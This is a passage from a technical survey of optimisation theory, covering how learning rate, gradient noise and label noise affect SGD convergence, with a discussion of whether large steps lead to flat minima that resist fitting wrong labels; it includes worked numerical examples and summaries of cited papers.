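Each step shrinks the old errors and adds a new one. The variance V of the weight stops changing when the two effects balance, which means V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ², or V = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). The loss is λθ²/2, so it stays above its minimum by an average of

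λV/2 = ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ))

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, use this result to explain why SGD at a constant rate never settles at the optimum. With σ² = 1 in both directions, the example gives:

| Learning rate η | Steps to shrink v a hundredfold | Steady excess loss, curvature 10 | Steady excess loss, curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 2,420 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
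| 0.1 | 458 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.19 | 240 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.19 to 0.019 cuts the residual error about 180-fold in the sharp direction and tenfold in the flat one. Most of the sharp direction's error at 0.19 arises because the rate is so close to the threshold that 2 − ηλ is only 0.1. Lowering the rate to 0.1 removes about 95% of that error and roughly doubles the training time.

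Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, combine speed and residual error in one formula. If the excess loss along a direction starts at L₀, its average after t steps is

(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ L₀ + (1 − (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ) · ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ))

The first term fades at a speed set by the learning rate, and the second grows towards the steady value. Up to η = 1/λ, raising the rate makes a direction with curvature λ converge faster but leaves a larger residual error. Beyond 1/λ, raising it further makes that direction slower and noisier, and the only reason to do so is to speed up flatter directions.

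Unlike the oscillation described earlier, which needs only curvature and dies out on a quadratic below the threshold, this jitter needs gradient noise and continues at any learning rate above zero. At η = 0.019 the weight never overshoots in the sharp direction, since the factor is 0.81, but it still wanders around the minimum. At η = 0.19 every random kick starts a slowly fading oscillation, and new kicks arrive before the old oscillations have died out. In a real network at the edge of stability, the loss also fluctuates under full-batch training, so fluctuation alone doesn't identify the cause. Rerunning with the full batch would remove the jitter and leave the other fluctuations.

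Many analyses replace SGD with a continuous-time process, which drops the ηλ from the denominator and gives an excess loss of ησ²/4. In the example, this is about 10% too low at η = 0.019 and too low by a factor of twenty at η = 0.19. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the exact covariance for steps of finite size. The steady state is also an idealisation for nearly flat directions. At a curvature of 0.0001 and η = 0.019, the effect of one step's noise takes about half a million steps to fade to a third of its original size, so the weights keep spreading for the whole run. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports that, near critical points of the loss, the weights stay confined in sharp directions but keep spreading in nearly flat ones.

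### Wrong labels add noise even at the best solution

If a model predicts its single weight θ for every example and the correct label is always 2, the gradient on each example is zero at θ = 2, so no mini-batch moves the weight away from there. If one label in ten is changed to 12, the average loss, taken as half the squared error, is lowest at θ = 3. At that point nine examples in ten have a gradient of 1 and the tenth has a gradient of −9. These cancel over the whole training set, but the gradient on a single example drawn at random has variance 9. With η = 0.1 and one example per step, the steady excess loss is 0.1 × 9/(2 × 1.9), or about 0.24, compared with zero when every label is correct.

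Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, worked out the general case for linear regression with random errors in the labels. The leading term of the gradient noise is the variance of the label errors, σ², times the covariance of the inputs, divided by the batch size, S. At small learning rates η, the variance of the weights around the solution is about ησ²/(2S) in every direction. Noise in the inputs has an effect of the same form.

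They also show that the noise disappears wherever the training loss is exactly zero, because each example's loss is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A network large enough to memorise its wrong labels therefore has extra gradient noise only until it has fitted them, whereas fresh label noise keeps adding gradient noise throughout training.

### Why decaying the learning rate works

A high rate covers distance quickly and a low rate settles closer to the minimum, so the natural approach is to start high and finish low. In the earlier example, the loss has curvatures 10 and 0.1 and noise σ² = 1. If training starts 10 units from the minimum in both directions and runs for 260 steps, the formula above gives an average excess loss of about 1.0 for a constant rate of 0.19, nearly all of it from jitter in the sharp direction. A constant rate of 0.019 gives about 1.87, nearly all of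 it from the remaining distance in the flat direction. Training for 240 steps at 0.19 and then 20 steps at 0.019 gives about 0.05.

How fast should the rate fall? For a single direction that has reached its steady state at rate η, the next step has a definite best size. Keeping the rate at η leaves the average loss where it is, and so does a rate of zero. Between them the loss after the step is a parabola in the rate, so its lowest point is halfway, at η/2. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that this sudden drop runs against the usual preference for smooth schedules. Repeating the calculation at every step gives the schedule

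ηₜ = η/(2 + tηλ)

which for large t falls as 1/t, and along which the excess loss also falls as 1/t. In the sharp direction of the example, ten such steps take the excess from 0.95 to 0.005.

Real losses have many curvatures, and a schedule that suits the sharpest one decays far too early for the flat ones. Theory for general smooth losses therefore has weaker requirements. Hu and colleagues restate a standard bound in which the average squared gradient goes to zero if the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the run cover any distance, and the finite sum of squares limits the total noise it accumulates. A constant rate fails the second condition, and a rate that falls as 1/t² fails the first.

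The case for a high initial learning rate is stronger when the loss has several valleys. According to *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020), a larger rate speeds convergence far more on such a loss than on one with a single valley, but it still leaves the final loss further above the minimum.

The timing of learning rate decay matters in practice. Hu and colleagues trained an image generator with about 675 million weights at a constant rate. They then decayed the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ over 40,000 steps, starting from each of five late checkpoints. They evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out jitter without changing the training steps. Decay improved the images for four of the checkpoints and made them slightly worse for the other. The decayed runs had the most stable weights but made less progress late in training.

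All of this concerns the training loss. In the one-weight example, decaying the rate removes the excess of 0.24 and takes the weight to exactly 3, but the correct answer is 2.

### Separable data allow steps of any size

Unlike a linear model with squared error, logistic regression, which classifies with a weighted sum of the inputs, has a curvature that changes with the weights, and here wrong labels can change the problem itself. With labels y = ±1 and inputs x, its loss is

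L(w) = average of ln(1 + exp(−y w·x))

Data are linearly separable if some weight vector w puts every example on its labelled side. Scaling up that w makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and the curvature shrinks as they grow. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) note in their tutorial, *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, that the sharpness of this loss never exceeds the loss for inputs of length at most 1. Once the loss is below 1/η, the sharpness is therefore below half the threshold 2/η, however large η is.

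Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, proved that full-batch gradient descent reaches this region with any learning rate η. When η is large, the loss may oscillate at first, for a number of steps at most proportional to η. It then falls steadily, roughly as 1/(ηt). Over T steps, a learning rate proportional to T balances the two phases and gives a final loss of about 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. They also constructed a dataset on which any run whose loss never rises has a final loss of at least a constant times 1/T, so a run on that dataset must go through the oscillations to get the faster rate.

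The step size can also grow during training. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data* (2023) compares a fixed step size with one that increases in proportion to the fall in the loss, and finds that the loss decreases exponentially with the increasing step size and polynomially with the fixed one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, showed that large adaptive step sizes of this kind bring the loss to any level, however small, in about 1/γ² steps. Here γ is the margin, the distance from the separating boundary to the nearest example. No method that uses only full-batch gradients is guaranteed to separate the data in substantially fewer steps.

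Later results show that a constant rate is nearly as good. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) found that for inputs with two coordinates, the oscillating phase stops getting longer once η is large enough. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) bounded the phase's length by a power of ln η for any number of coordinates. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) proved that on a given dataset, a fixed number of steps reaches any target loss if η is large enough. As η grows, gradient descent turns into a version of the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects the weights only for examples it gets wrong and stops after finitely many corrections on separable data.

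All of these results depend on the data being separable. The 2023 paper made a census dataset separable for its experiment by fitting a classifier and removing every example it misclassified.

### Wrong labels can bring the minimiser back to a finite point

If n identical inputs of length 1 are all labelled +1, the data are separable and any learning rate works. If a fraction p of the labels is then flipped, the loss has a finite minimum, because an ever larger weight would make the model ever more confident and wrong on the flipped examples. At this minimum the model assigns probability 1 − p to the label +1, and the curvature is p(1 − p). Keeping the curvature below the threshold 2/η therefore requires a learning rate below 2/(p(1 − p)). This limit falls as label noise increases, from about 202 with 1% of the labels wrong to about 22 with 10% and about 8.3 with 40%.

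Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, asked whether staying below this ceiling is enough. They study full-batch gradient descent at a constant rate, with λ the sharpness at the minimiser. Above 2/λ, the weights cannot settle there. They enter cycles, first of two points, then of four and more, and eventually move chaotically. Below 2/λ, a run that starts close enough to the minimiser converges to it. Runs from elsewhere may not:

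| Learning rate | One input coordinate | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/λ | converges from any start | a cycle is possible |
| Between 1/λ and 2/λ | a cycle is possible | a cycle is possible |

"Possible" means that for each such rate there is a dataset and a starting point that lead to a cycle. One construction uses 250 inputs of 1, 200 inputs of −1 and 15 inputs of 70, all with the label +1. The inputs of −1 act as mislabelled examples and make the minimiser finite. The inputs of 70 produce almost no gradient while the weight is positive, but a huge one when a step overshoots below zero. This returns the weight to where it started, and at η = 1.5/λ the run repeats the same seven points forever.

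Such outliers are rare in prepared data. On two real non-separable datasets with inputs scaled to between −1 and 1, runs from 1,024 starting points per learning rate showed no clear cycle below 2/λ. Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* that equal-length inputs prevent cycles when there is only one coordinate, so the flipped-label example above converges at every rate below its ceiling. Cycles remain possible with more coordinates, though the examples that produce them are extremely lopsided.

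Large steps can still help on such data. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design*, assume normally distributed inputs and labels that are randomly wrong, more often near the class boundary. Gradient descent started from zero gets close to the true weights at any fixed learning rate between 0 and 8. A rate proportional to the length of the true weight vector can be well above 8 and converges faster, but their proof requires a start already close to the solution.

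### Faster convergence can be harmful

Training data with wrong labels can still be separable. If a linear model has at least as many independent input directions as training examples, it can fit any labelling, and the minimiser is again at infinity. Large steps then speed up the fitting of both wrong and correct labels.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues analysed this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), with labels so noisy that even the best possible classifier makes a constant share of errors. As gradient descent converges on the training data, its logistic loss on new data grows without bound, because the model becomes ever more confident in predictions that are sometimes wrong. If training stops at the right time, this loss approaches the best possible value as the training set grows.

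For a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits every training label also needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best error rate, while the stopped run needs only polynomially many. This holds however the classifier reaches a perfect fit, so changing the learning rate can help only if it prevents one. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the guarantee for the stopped run assumes perfect tuning.

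In the one-weight example, a run that starts at θ = 0 passes the correct value 2 on its way to 3. With full-batch steps, this takes about 10 steps at η = 0.1 and about 109 at η = 0.01. The larger rate reaches the correct value sooner and also moves past it sooner. A small rate protects only because a run of fixed length may end before θ moves far past 2.

Good predictions can even require high training error. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, show this for linear regression with correct labels, where each input hides one informative coordinate among many irrelevant ones. Take a single training example with d = 1,000 irrelevant coordinates and an informative coordinate of variance γ = 100, and scale test error so that always predicting zero scores 1. The step that fits the example exactly has a test error of 0.83. A step ten times larger gives the lowest test error, 0.09,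 but overshoots the training label so far that the training error is 81. With more examples, a single pass of SGD at a large constant rate also reaches low test error in this way. The large rate works because SGD sees each example only once. In the one-example case, the best step size is five times the stability threshold, so repeating the step on the same example would diverge.

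## Whether large learning rates lead to flat minima

Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle in a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. A common argument is that training with a large η must therefore end in a flat minimum, but this follows only if a sharpness below 2/η counts as flat and training tends to reach the flatter of the remaining minima.

### The original case for flat minima

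Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and roughly constant. They argue that weights in a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than weights in a sharp one, so the network can be described in fewer bits. If each of 100 weights can vary by 0.1 without harm, describing them takes about 332 fewer bits than if each can vary by only 0.01, because each weight needs one fewer decimal digit, or about 3.3 bits. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best explanation of the data is the one that takes the fewest bits to state, which suggests that the network with the shorter description will do better on new data.

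Their algorithm, flat minimum search, adds this number of bits to the training loss as a penalty. They first tested it on deciding whether the first coordinate of a point in the plane was above zero. They mislabelled 5% of the points and added noise to the coordinates, so even the best classifier would be wrong 9.27% of the time. After training on 200 points, ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this minimum, because they kept adjusting their weights to fit the outliers. Ten networks trained with flat minimum search all came within 0.25 points of it. This supports the idea that flat solutions resist corruption, at least on a task with one straight boundary, but the flatness came from the penalty rather than from large steps.

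The link to ordinary training came later, through the batch size. According to Grosse's lecture slides *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference* (2022), Keskar and colleagues claimed in 2017 that large batches lead to sharper minima and that sharper minima generalise worse. Shallue and colleagues then tested many tasks and networks and never saw large batches do worse. They pointed to two flaws in earlier comparisons. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals using statistics of the current mini-batch, regularises more strongly when batches are small. Some studies also fixed the number of epochs, which gave the large-batch runs fewer updates.

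### Measures of sharpness can disagree

Besides the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, four other measures are common:

- The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so many moderately curved directions can outweigh one very steep one.
- The worst-case rise is the most the loss can increase when the weights move by at most a distance ρ. Near a minimum it is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that takes its gradient at a nearby point of higher loss, aims to keep this rise small.
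- The average rise is the expected increase in loss when random noise with standard deviation s shifts every weight. Near a minimum it is about ½s² times the trace.
- The volume is the size of the connected region in which the loss stays within a fixed amount of its minimum, which is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition.

A network with 50 weights could have two minima, A and B. At A, one direction has curvature 100 and the other 49 have curvature 1. At B, all 50 directions have curvature 10.

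| Measure | Minimum A | Minimum B | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 10 | B |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | B |
| Trace | 149 | 500 | A |
| Average rise, s = 0.1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | A |
| Volume, relative to B | 10²⁴ | 1 | A |

The stability threshold applies only to the largest eigenvalue. At η = 0.05 the threshold is 40, so gradient descent can settle at B but not at A. A large learning rate would then lead to B, which is the sharper minimum by three of the five measures.

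### Rescaling the layers changes the sharpness and not the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so multiplying its input weights by ten multiplies its output by ten, and dividing its output weights by ten cancels the change. The network then has different weights but computes exactly the same function.

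The smallest example is the network f(x) = b·max(0, ax), with weights a and b, trained on one point, x = 1 with target 1. When a is positive, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², so every positive pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. All these pairs compute the same function, which returns x for positive inputs and zero otherwise, so they have the same test error. But the Hessian at such a pair has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b², so the sharpness is 2 at a = b = 1, about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, and about 10,000 at a = 100 and b = 0.01.

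Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian, another set of weights computes the same function and is arbitrarily sharp. The trace of the Hessian fails as a measure in the same way. The worst-case rise in loss also fails, because shrinking one layer far enough lets a small shift of the weights set that layer, and so the network's output, to zero. In the example, with a = 0.1 and b = 10, a shift of 0.1 removes the output and raises the loss to 0.5. The volume measure fails because the weights can move any distance along the curve ab = 1 without changing the loss, so every minimum has infinite volume and all are equally flat. In deeper networks, the same rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. The only measure they examined and could not show to fail was the worst-case rise when the shift has to lie in a random subspace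 of the weights.

One reply is to measure shifts relative to the weights. If random noise changes each weight by 1% of its own size, the effect on the product ab is the same at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), so rescaling no longer matters. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, make the measure invariant in a more general way. They define sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each small change in the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities. Rescaling changes G and H in the same way, so its effects cancel.

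The proof assumes that G has an inverse, but G has none for the networks Dinh and colleagues discuss. Moving along ab = 1 doesn't change any prediction, so G is zero in that direction. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues estimate only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to avoid dividing by nearly zero. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate is only approximately invariant.

Another reply is to consider the flattest version of each function. For a fixed product ab, a² + b² is smallest when the two weights have equal size, where it equals 2|ab|. A network that multiplies positive inputs by w therefore has a sharpness of at least 2|w| on this example, however w is split between its layers. Low sharpness restricts the function, although high sharpness does not. A run at learning rate η can settle only if 2|w| is at most 2/η, which means |w| is at most 1/η. The theorem of Qiao and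 colleagues for networks with a single input also shows that low sharpness restricts the function, so the rescaling objection doesn't refute it.

This reply doesn't cover networks that use weight normalisation, a common technique that writes a weight vector as a length times a direction v/‖v‖. Multiplying v by ten doesn't change the network's outputs, but it divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Dinh and colleagues note that any minimum can therefore be made arbitrarily flat or sharp in v, so we can't conclude anything even from low sharpness unless the size of v is also fixed.

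### What the stability limit excludes

In 2018 Wu, Ma and E proposed that the stability limit explains why training reaches some solutions that fit the data and not others. A higher learning rate η leaves fewer minima where gradient descent can stay.

Mini-batch SGD can be unstable at minima where full-batch training with the same learning rate is stable, especially if the curvature varies a lot between examples. Suppose a solution fits every example. Along some direction, half the examples have curvature 20 and the other half have curvature 0. The average is 10, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.2. With one example per step at η = 0.15, each step multiplies the displacement from the solution by −2 or 1, so the displacement grows. The average squared displacement shrinks only if η is below 0.1.

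The limit says which minima training cannot keep, and nothing about which of the others it will choose. The two-weight network shows the difference. Starting from a = 4 and b = 0, gradient descent gives:

| Learning rate η | Threshold 2/η | Final sharpness | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | very high | 16.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 15.9 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

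The flattest perfect fit has a sharpness of 2, and none of these runs comes near it. At η = 0.1, the solution that infinitely small steps would reach is below the sharpness threshold, so the run ends very close to it. At η = 0.14, that solution is above the threshold, so the weights oscillate until they reach one below it. They stop there, at a solution more than five times as sharp as the flattest perfect fit.

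Each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²e², where e is the current error, ab − 1. Small steps barely change the imbalance, while large ones keep the error large through the oscillations, so the imbalance shrinks until the oscillations die out. The first three runs also end with exactly the same function, so the larger learning rate lowered the sharpness without improving accuracy.

At η = 0.2 the swings are so large that a becomes negative after six steps. The unit then outputs zero for the training example, the gradient becomes zero, and the weights stop in a perfectly flat region with the same loss they started with. This resembles the runs of Galli and colleagues that stalled in very flat regions.

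Full-batch training of deep networks usually runs at the edge of stability, where sharpness stays near the maximum the learning rate allows. A higher learning rate leads to lower final sharpness because it lowers that maximum. Any preference for minima flatter than this limit requires must have another cause, and the usual candidate is noise in training.

### Fresh label noise adds a penalty on sharpness

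The clearest proof of such a preference concerns noise that the training procedure adds on purpose. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, study SGD with squared error, where every step adds +σ or −σ at random to each label in the mini-batch. They show that this procedure behaves like gradient descent on the training loss plus a penalty:

L(θ) + (ησ²/B) R(θ)

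Here B is the batch size, and R depends on the eigenvalues h₁, h₂, … of the Hessian:

R = −(1/2η) Σ ln(1 − ηhᵢ/2) = Σ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + η²hᵢ³/48 + …)

The penalty arises from the same drift towards less steep valley walls as self-stabilisation. Here, label noise causes the swings across the valley, and it does so at any learning rate, however small. In a direction with curvature h, the average squared swing settles at (ησ²/B)/(2 − ηh). The slope of the penalty equals this value times half the rate at which h changes along the valley.

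The learning rate enters twice. Doubling η doubles the factor in front of R, as halving the batch size does. It also changes what R penalises. As η approaches zero, R becomes a quarter of the trace. As η approaches the stability limit, R depends more and more on the largest eigenvalue alone. At η = 0.1, where the threshold is 20, the contributions are:

| Curvature h | Contribution to R | A quarter of h |
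|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 15.0 | 4.75 |

Momentum divides the factor in front of R by 1 − β, which makes the penalty ten times as strong at the common setting of β = 0.9.

The theorem shows that label noise brings the weights close to a point where the slope of the combined loss is nearly zero. That point need not be the lowest point of that loss, so the theorem does not prove that label noise finds the flattest minimum. The proof also requires a smooth model, a start close to a solution with almost zero loss, and a learning rate clearly below the threshold.

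Damian, Ma and Lee tested the prediction from two starting points with poor test accuracy. For the first, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent until it fitted every label, which gave 76% test accuracy. For the second, they trained the network on random labels and then on the true ones, which gave 48%. Ordinary SGD would stay at either point, because the gradient of every example is zero there. Training with fresh label flips, at a probability of 0.2 per step, moved the network away from both. The network reached the accuracy of normal SGD training from the first start and came within one percentage point of that accuracy from the second. Test accuracy rose as the trace fell, and larger learning rates had a stronger effect.

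Wrong labels that are fixed in the data behave differently from labels flipped afresh at each step. Once a large network has fitted the fixed labels, the noise that would have pushed its weights towards flatter regions is gone, so the theorem gives no reason to expect flatter solutions from a mislabelled dataset. With fresh flips at a probability of 0.2, a true label of +1 averages 0.6 over many steps, which still has the right sign. The recovery from the 48% start suggests that fresh noise may even undo earlier memorisation.

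### Fresh label noise when the signal is weak

Fresh label noise can also prevent the memorisation of distorted inputs. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, study a two-class problem in which each input has two parts. One part is a fixed signal vector, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class, and the other is random noise unrelated to the class. The signal is weak compared with the noise, and all the dataset's labels are correct.

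They proved that a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent reaches arbitrarily low training loss but still misclassifies at least 24% of new inputs. The network fits the training examples using their noise, and the loss is already small before it has learned the signal. If training instead flips each label with a small probability at every step, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²). Here d is the input dimension, n is the number of examples and C is a constant, so the bound is tiny when d is much larger than n².

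The flips stop the memorisation by limiting how confident the network can become about an example. Let z be the network's output on that example, with positive values meaning the correct class. Under the logistic loss, an unflipped label pushes z up with force 1/(1 + eᶻ) and a flipped one pushes it down with force 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If labels are flipped with probability p, the two cancel on average at z = ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.1. Memorising the example's noise therefore cannot raise z indefinitely. The gradient also never vanishes, so the signal, which all the examples share, keeps growing.

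In an experiment with a VGG-16 network on part of CIFAR-10, Huang, Han and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of the images. Flipping labels anew during training improved test accuracy at every noise level, and the gain was larger for noisier images. Their proof does not use flatness. It does not rely on large steps either, since the theorem sets an upper limit on the learning rate. With label flips, learning the signal takes more steps than plain gradient descent needs to fit the training set.

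### Whether stochastic gradient descent seeks flatness

Ordinary SGD has mini-batch noise even when nobody adds any to the labels. Grosse sets out a 2021 result by Smith and colleagues for small learning rates. On average, SGD follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on the loss plus

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + ((N − B)/(N − 1)) · (η/4B) · tr C

where N is the number of training examples and C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The second term grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. For a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was higher than the one that gave the best training accuracy. The difference disappeared when the researchers added the penalty to the loss explicitly. This is good evidence that part of the benefit of large steps comes from an implicit penalty. The penalty is on the size and spread of the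 gradients, though, and it favours flatness only as far as C resembles the Hessian.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, built a model in which the two come apart. It is a linear network with several layers, trained with squared error on data from a linear rule plus label noise that the network cannot fit. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, small-step SGD picks the one where mini-batch gradients fluctuate least. If output j has label noise of variance σⱼ² and ∇fⱼ is its gradient with respect to the weights, then

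gradient fluctuation = average of Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖∇fⱼ‖²

trace of the Hessian = average of Σⱼ ‖∇fⱼ‖²

When every output is equally noisy, the two sums are proportional and SGD finds the flattest solution. When the noise is uneven, it can settle at a much sharper one. For a two-layer network that has to copy two inputs to two outputs, their formula gives these traces:

| Ratio of the two noise levels (standard deviations) | Trace where SGD settles | Lowest possible trace |
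|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 146 | 8 |

The cause is the rescaling described by Dinh and colleagues. When SGD updates the noisy output's weights, it multiplies each hidden signal by that output's error, so a large hidden signal for the quiet output adds noise to the updates. SGD shrinks this signal and compensates with a larger output weight. At a noise ratio of 10, the weights for the quiet output end up at about 0.38 in the first layer and 2.7 in the second, whereas balanced weights would both be 1. All the solutions in the table compute the same function, so sharpness doesn't affect test error in this model.

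Xu and colleagues also found that more uneven label noise led to a larger trace in small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch training stopped the sharpening. It is less clear whether the effect carries over to ordinary mislabelled images. Under cross-entropy with two classes, if a label is positive with probability q and the network predicts exactly q, the gradient with respect to the output has variance q(1 − q), which is also the curvature. Fluctuation and trace then agree again, however much q varies between images. Xu and colleagues' cross-entropy test on handwritten digits used soft labels, made by adding Gaussian noise to the correct ones, and these don't have this property.

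In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion by experiment. They trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits with batches of 50 and η = 0.05. At various points they copied the network and continued training the copy with the full batch. Without mini-batch noise, each copy settled into the valley it was already in. Copies made later ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss, so SGD had been moving between valleys during early training.

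The moves eventually stopped. Yang and colleagues compared which test images the copies got wrong and found that after a certain step, which they call the freezing time, all later copies made nearly the same mistakes. They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batches of 10 to 500, running each setting 20 times. With time measured as steps multiplied by η, a larger ratio η/B delayed the freezing and led to flatter final solutions. Test accuracy hardly changed on this easy task.

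Their explanation assumes that gradient noise is proportional to curvature, so the weights escape more easily from sharp valleys. Suppose the barrier between two valleys is four times the noise level in the sharper valley and eight times the noise level in the flatter one. Their formula then puts the weights in the flatter valley about 99% of the time. Doubling the noise lowers this to 91%, which seems to contradict the experiment. In their account, however, the barrier grows during training until the weights can no longer move between valleys. Stronger noise keeps the weights moving for longer, and by the time they settle, the valleys differ more in how well they hold the weights. This more than makes up for the weaker preference for flat valleys at any given barrier height. The explanation doesn't rely on the 2/η limit, because all the valleys it considers are stable at the learning rate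 used.

Yang and colleagues measure flatness as one divided by the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues. By this measure, minimum A in the earlier table is about six times as flat as B, although A's largest eigenvalue is ten times B's. They acknowledge that rescaling can also change the measure, but argue that it affects all the copies alike. Cross-entropy curvature also shrinks as a network becomes more confident, which may account for some of the difference between settings. Neither problem affects the comparison of mistakes, so the evidence that SGD moves between valleys early and then stops is stronger than the evidence about how flat those valleys are.

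Both results can be true. Xu and colleagues describe a slow drift among solutions that compute the same function, driven by persistent label noise. Their theory applies as the learning rate approaches zero, and they leave open whether large steps would suppress the sharpening. Yang and colleagues observed moves between different functions, early in training and on correctly labelled data, where the noise fades as the network fits the examples. In both cases SGD moves towards places where its noise is weaker, but the two groups disagree about whether those places are flat. Ahmed and colleagues found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the gradient noise had nearly the same shape as the Fisher matrix, though not the size that theory predicts. This favours Yang and colleagues' assumption for ordinary image classification.

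## Whether a flat solution can fit wrong labels

A large learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. This protects a network from corrupted data only if fitting the corruption takes more curvature than the limit allows. That has been proved for squared error with a single number as input. With the logistic loss, or with inputs that have many coordinates, some very flat networks can fit any labels.

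### The shift argument

The usual intuition is that the test loss surface has nearly the same shape as the training loss surface but is shifted by a small distance δ in weight space, since both losses are averages over examples from the same source. At a training minimum with curvature λ in the direction of the shift, the test loss would then be higher than the training loss by about λδ²/2. With δ = 0.1, the difference is 0.01 for λ = 2 and 1 for λ = 200.

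This picture assumes that the shift δ is the same at sharp and flat minima, which fails even in linear regression with one weight. Suppose each label is wx plus a random error of variance σ², and let λ be the average of x², which is the curvature of the loss. The weight that best fits n training examples differs from the true w by a random amount with variance σ²/(nλ). The excess test loss λδ²/2 therefore averages σ²/(2n), which doesn't depend on λ, because the data determine the weight more accurately where the loss is more sharply curved. With σ = 1 and n = 100, the typical shift is 0.07 for λ = 2 and 0.007 for λ = 200, but the average excess loss is 0.005 in both cases. The rescaling objection, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) restates, also applies to the shift argument.

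The picture also assumes that every training minimum has a matching test minimum nearby, but this fails when labels are wrong. A network that has fitted 20% wrong labels has a training loss near zero, but it misclassifies a fifth of the same images when scored against their true labels. At a flat minimum, a small shift in the weights barely changes the outputs, so it cannot explain the gap between the low training loss and the high loss on the true labels. For wrong labels, the argument instead needs a proof that no flat solution fits them.

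### Fitting noisy points takes many sharp bends

Such a proof exists for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared error. Their output is a chain of straight segments, and each hidden unit adds one bend.

Suppose the true function is zero, but the labels at 101 equally spaced inputs from −1 to 1 are alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. Neighbouring inputs are 0.02 apart, so a network that passes through every label has a slope that alternates between 10 and −10. The slope changes by 20 at each of the 99 inner points, a total of 1,980. With 201 inputs, each change is twice as large and there are about twice as many, so the total is 7,960. The slope of x² changes by only 4 over the same range. The total change in slope needed to fit every label grows with the square of the number of inputs, and this also holds when the errors are random.

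Bends cost curvature because every bend needs weights, and the output is sensitive to those weights. Consider a unit w₂·max(0, w₁x + b) that bends at x = t, and let c = |w₁w₂| be the change in slope there. Let P be the share of training inputs on the side where the unit is active, m their average distance from the bend and a their average value. The derivatives of the output with respect to w₂, w₁ and b, averaged over the training set, have sizes |w₁|Pm, |w₂|P|a| and |w₂|P. The sum of their squares is

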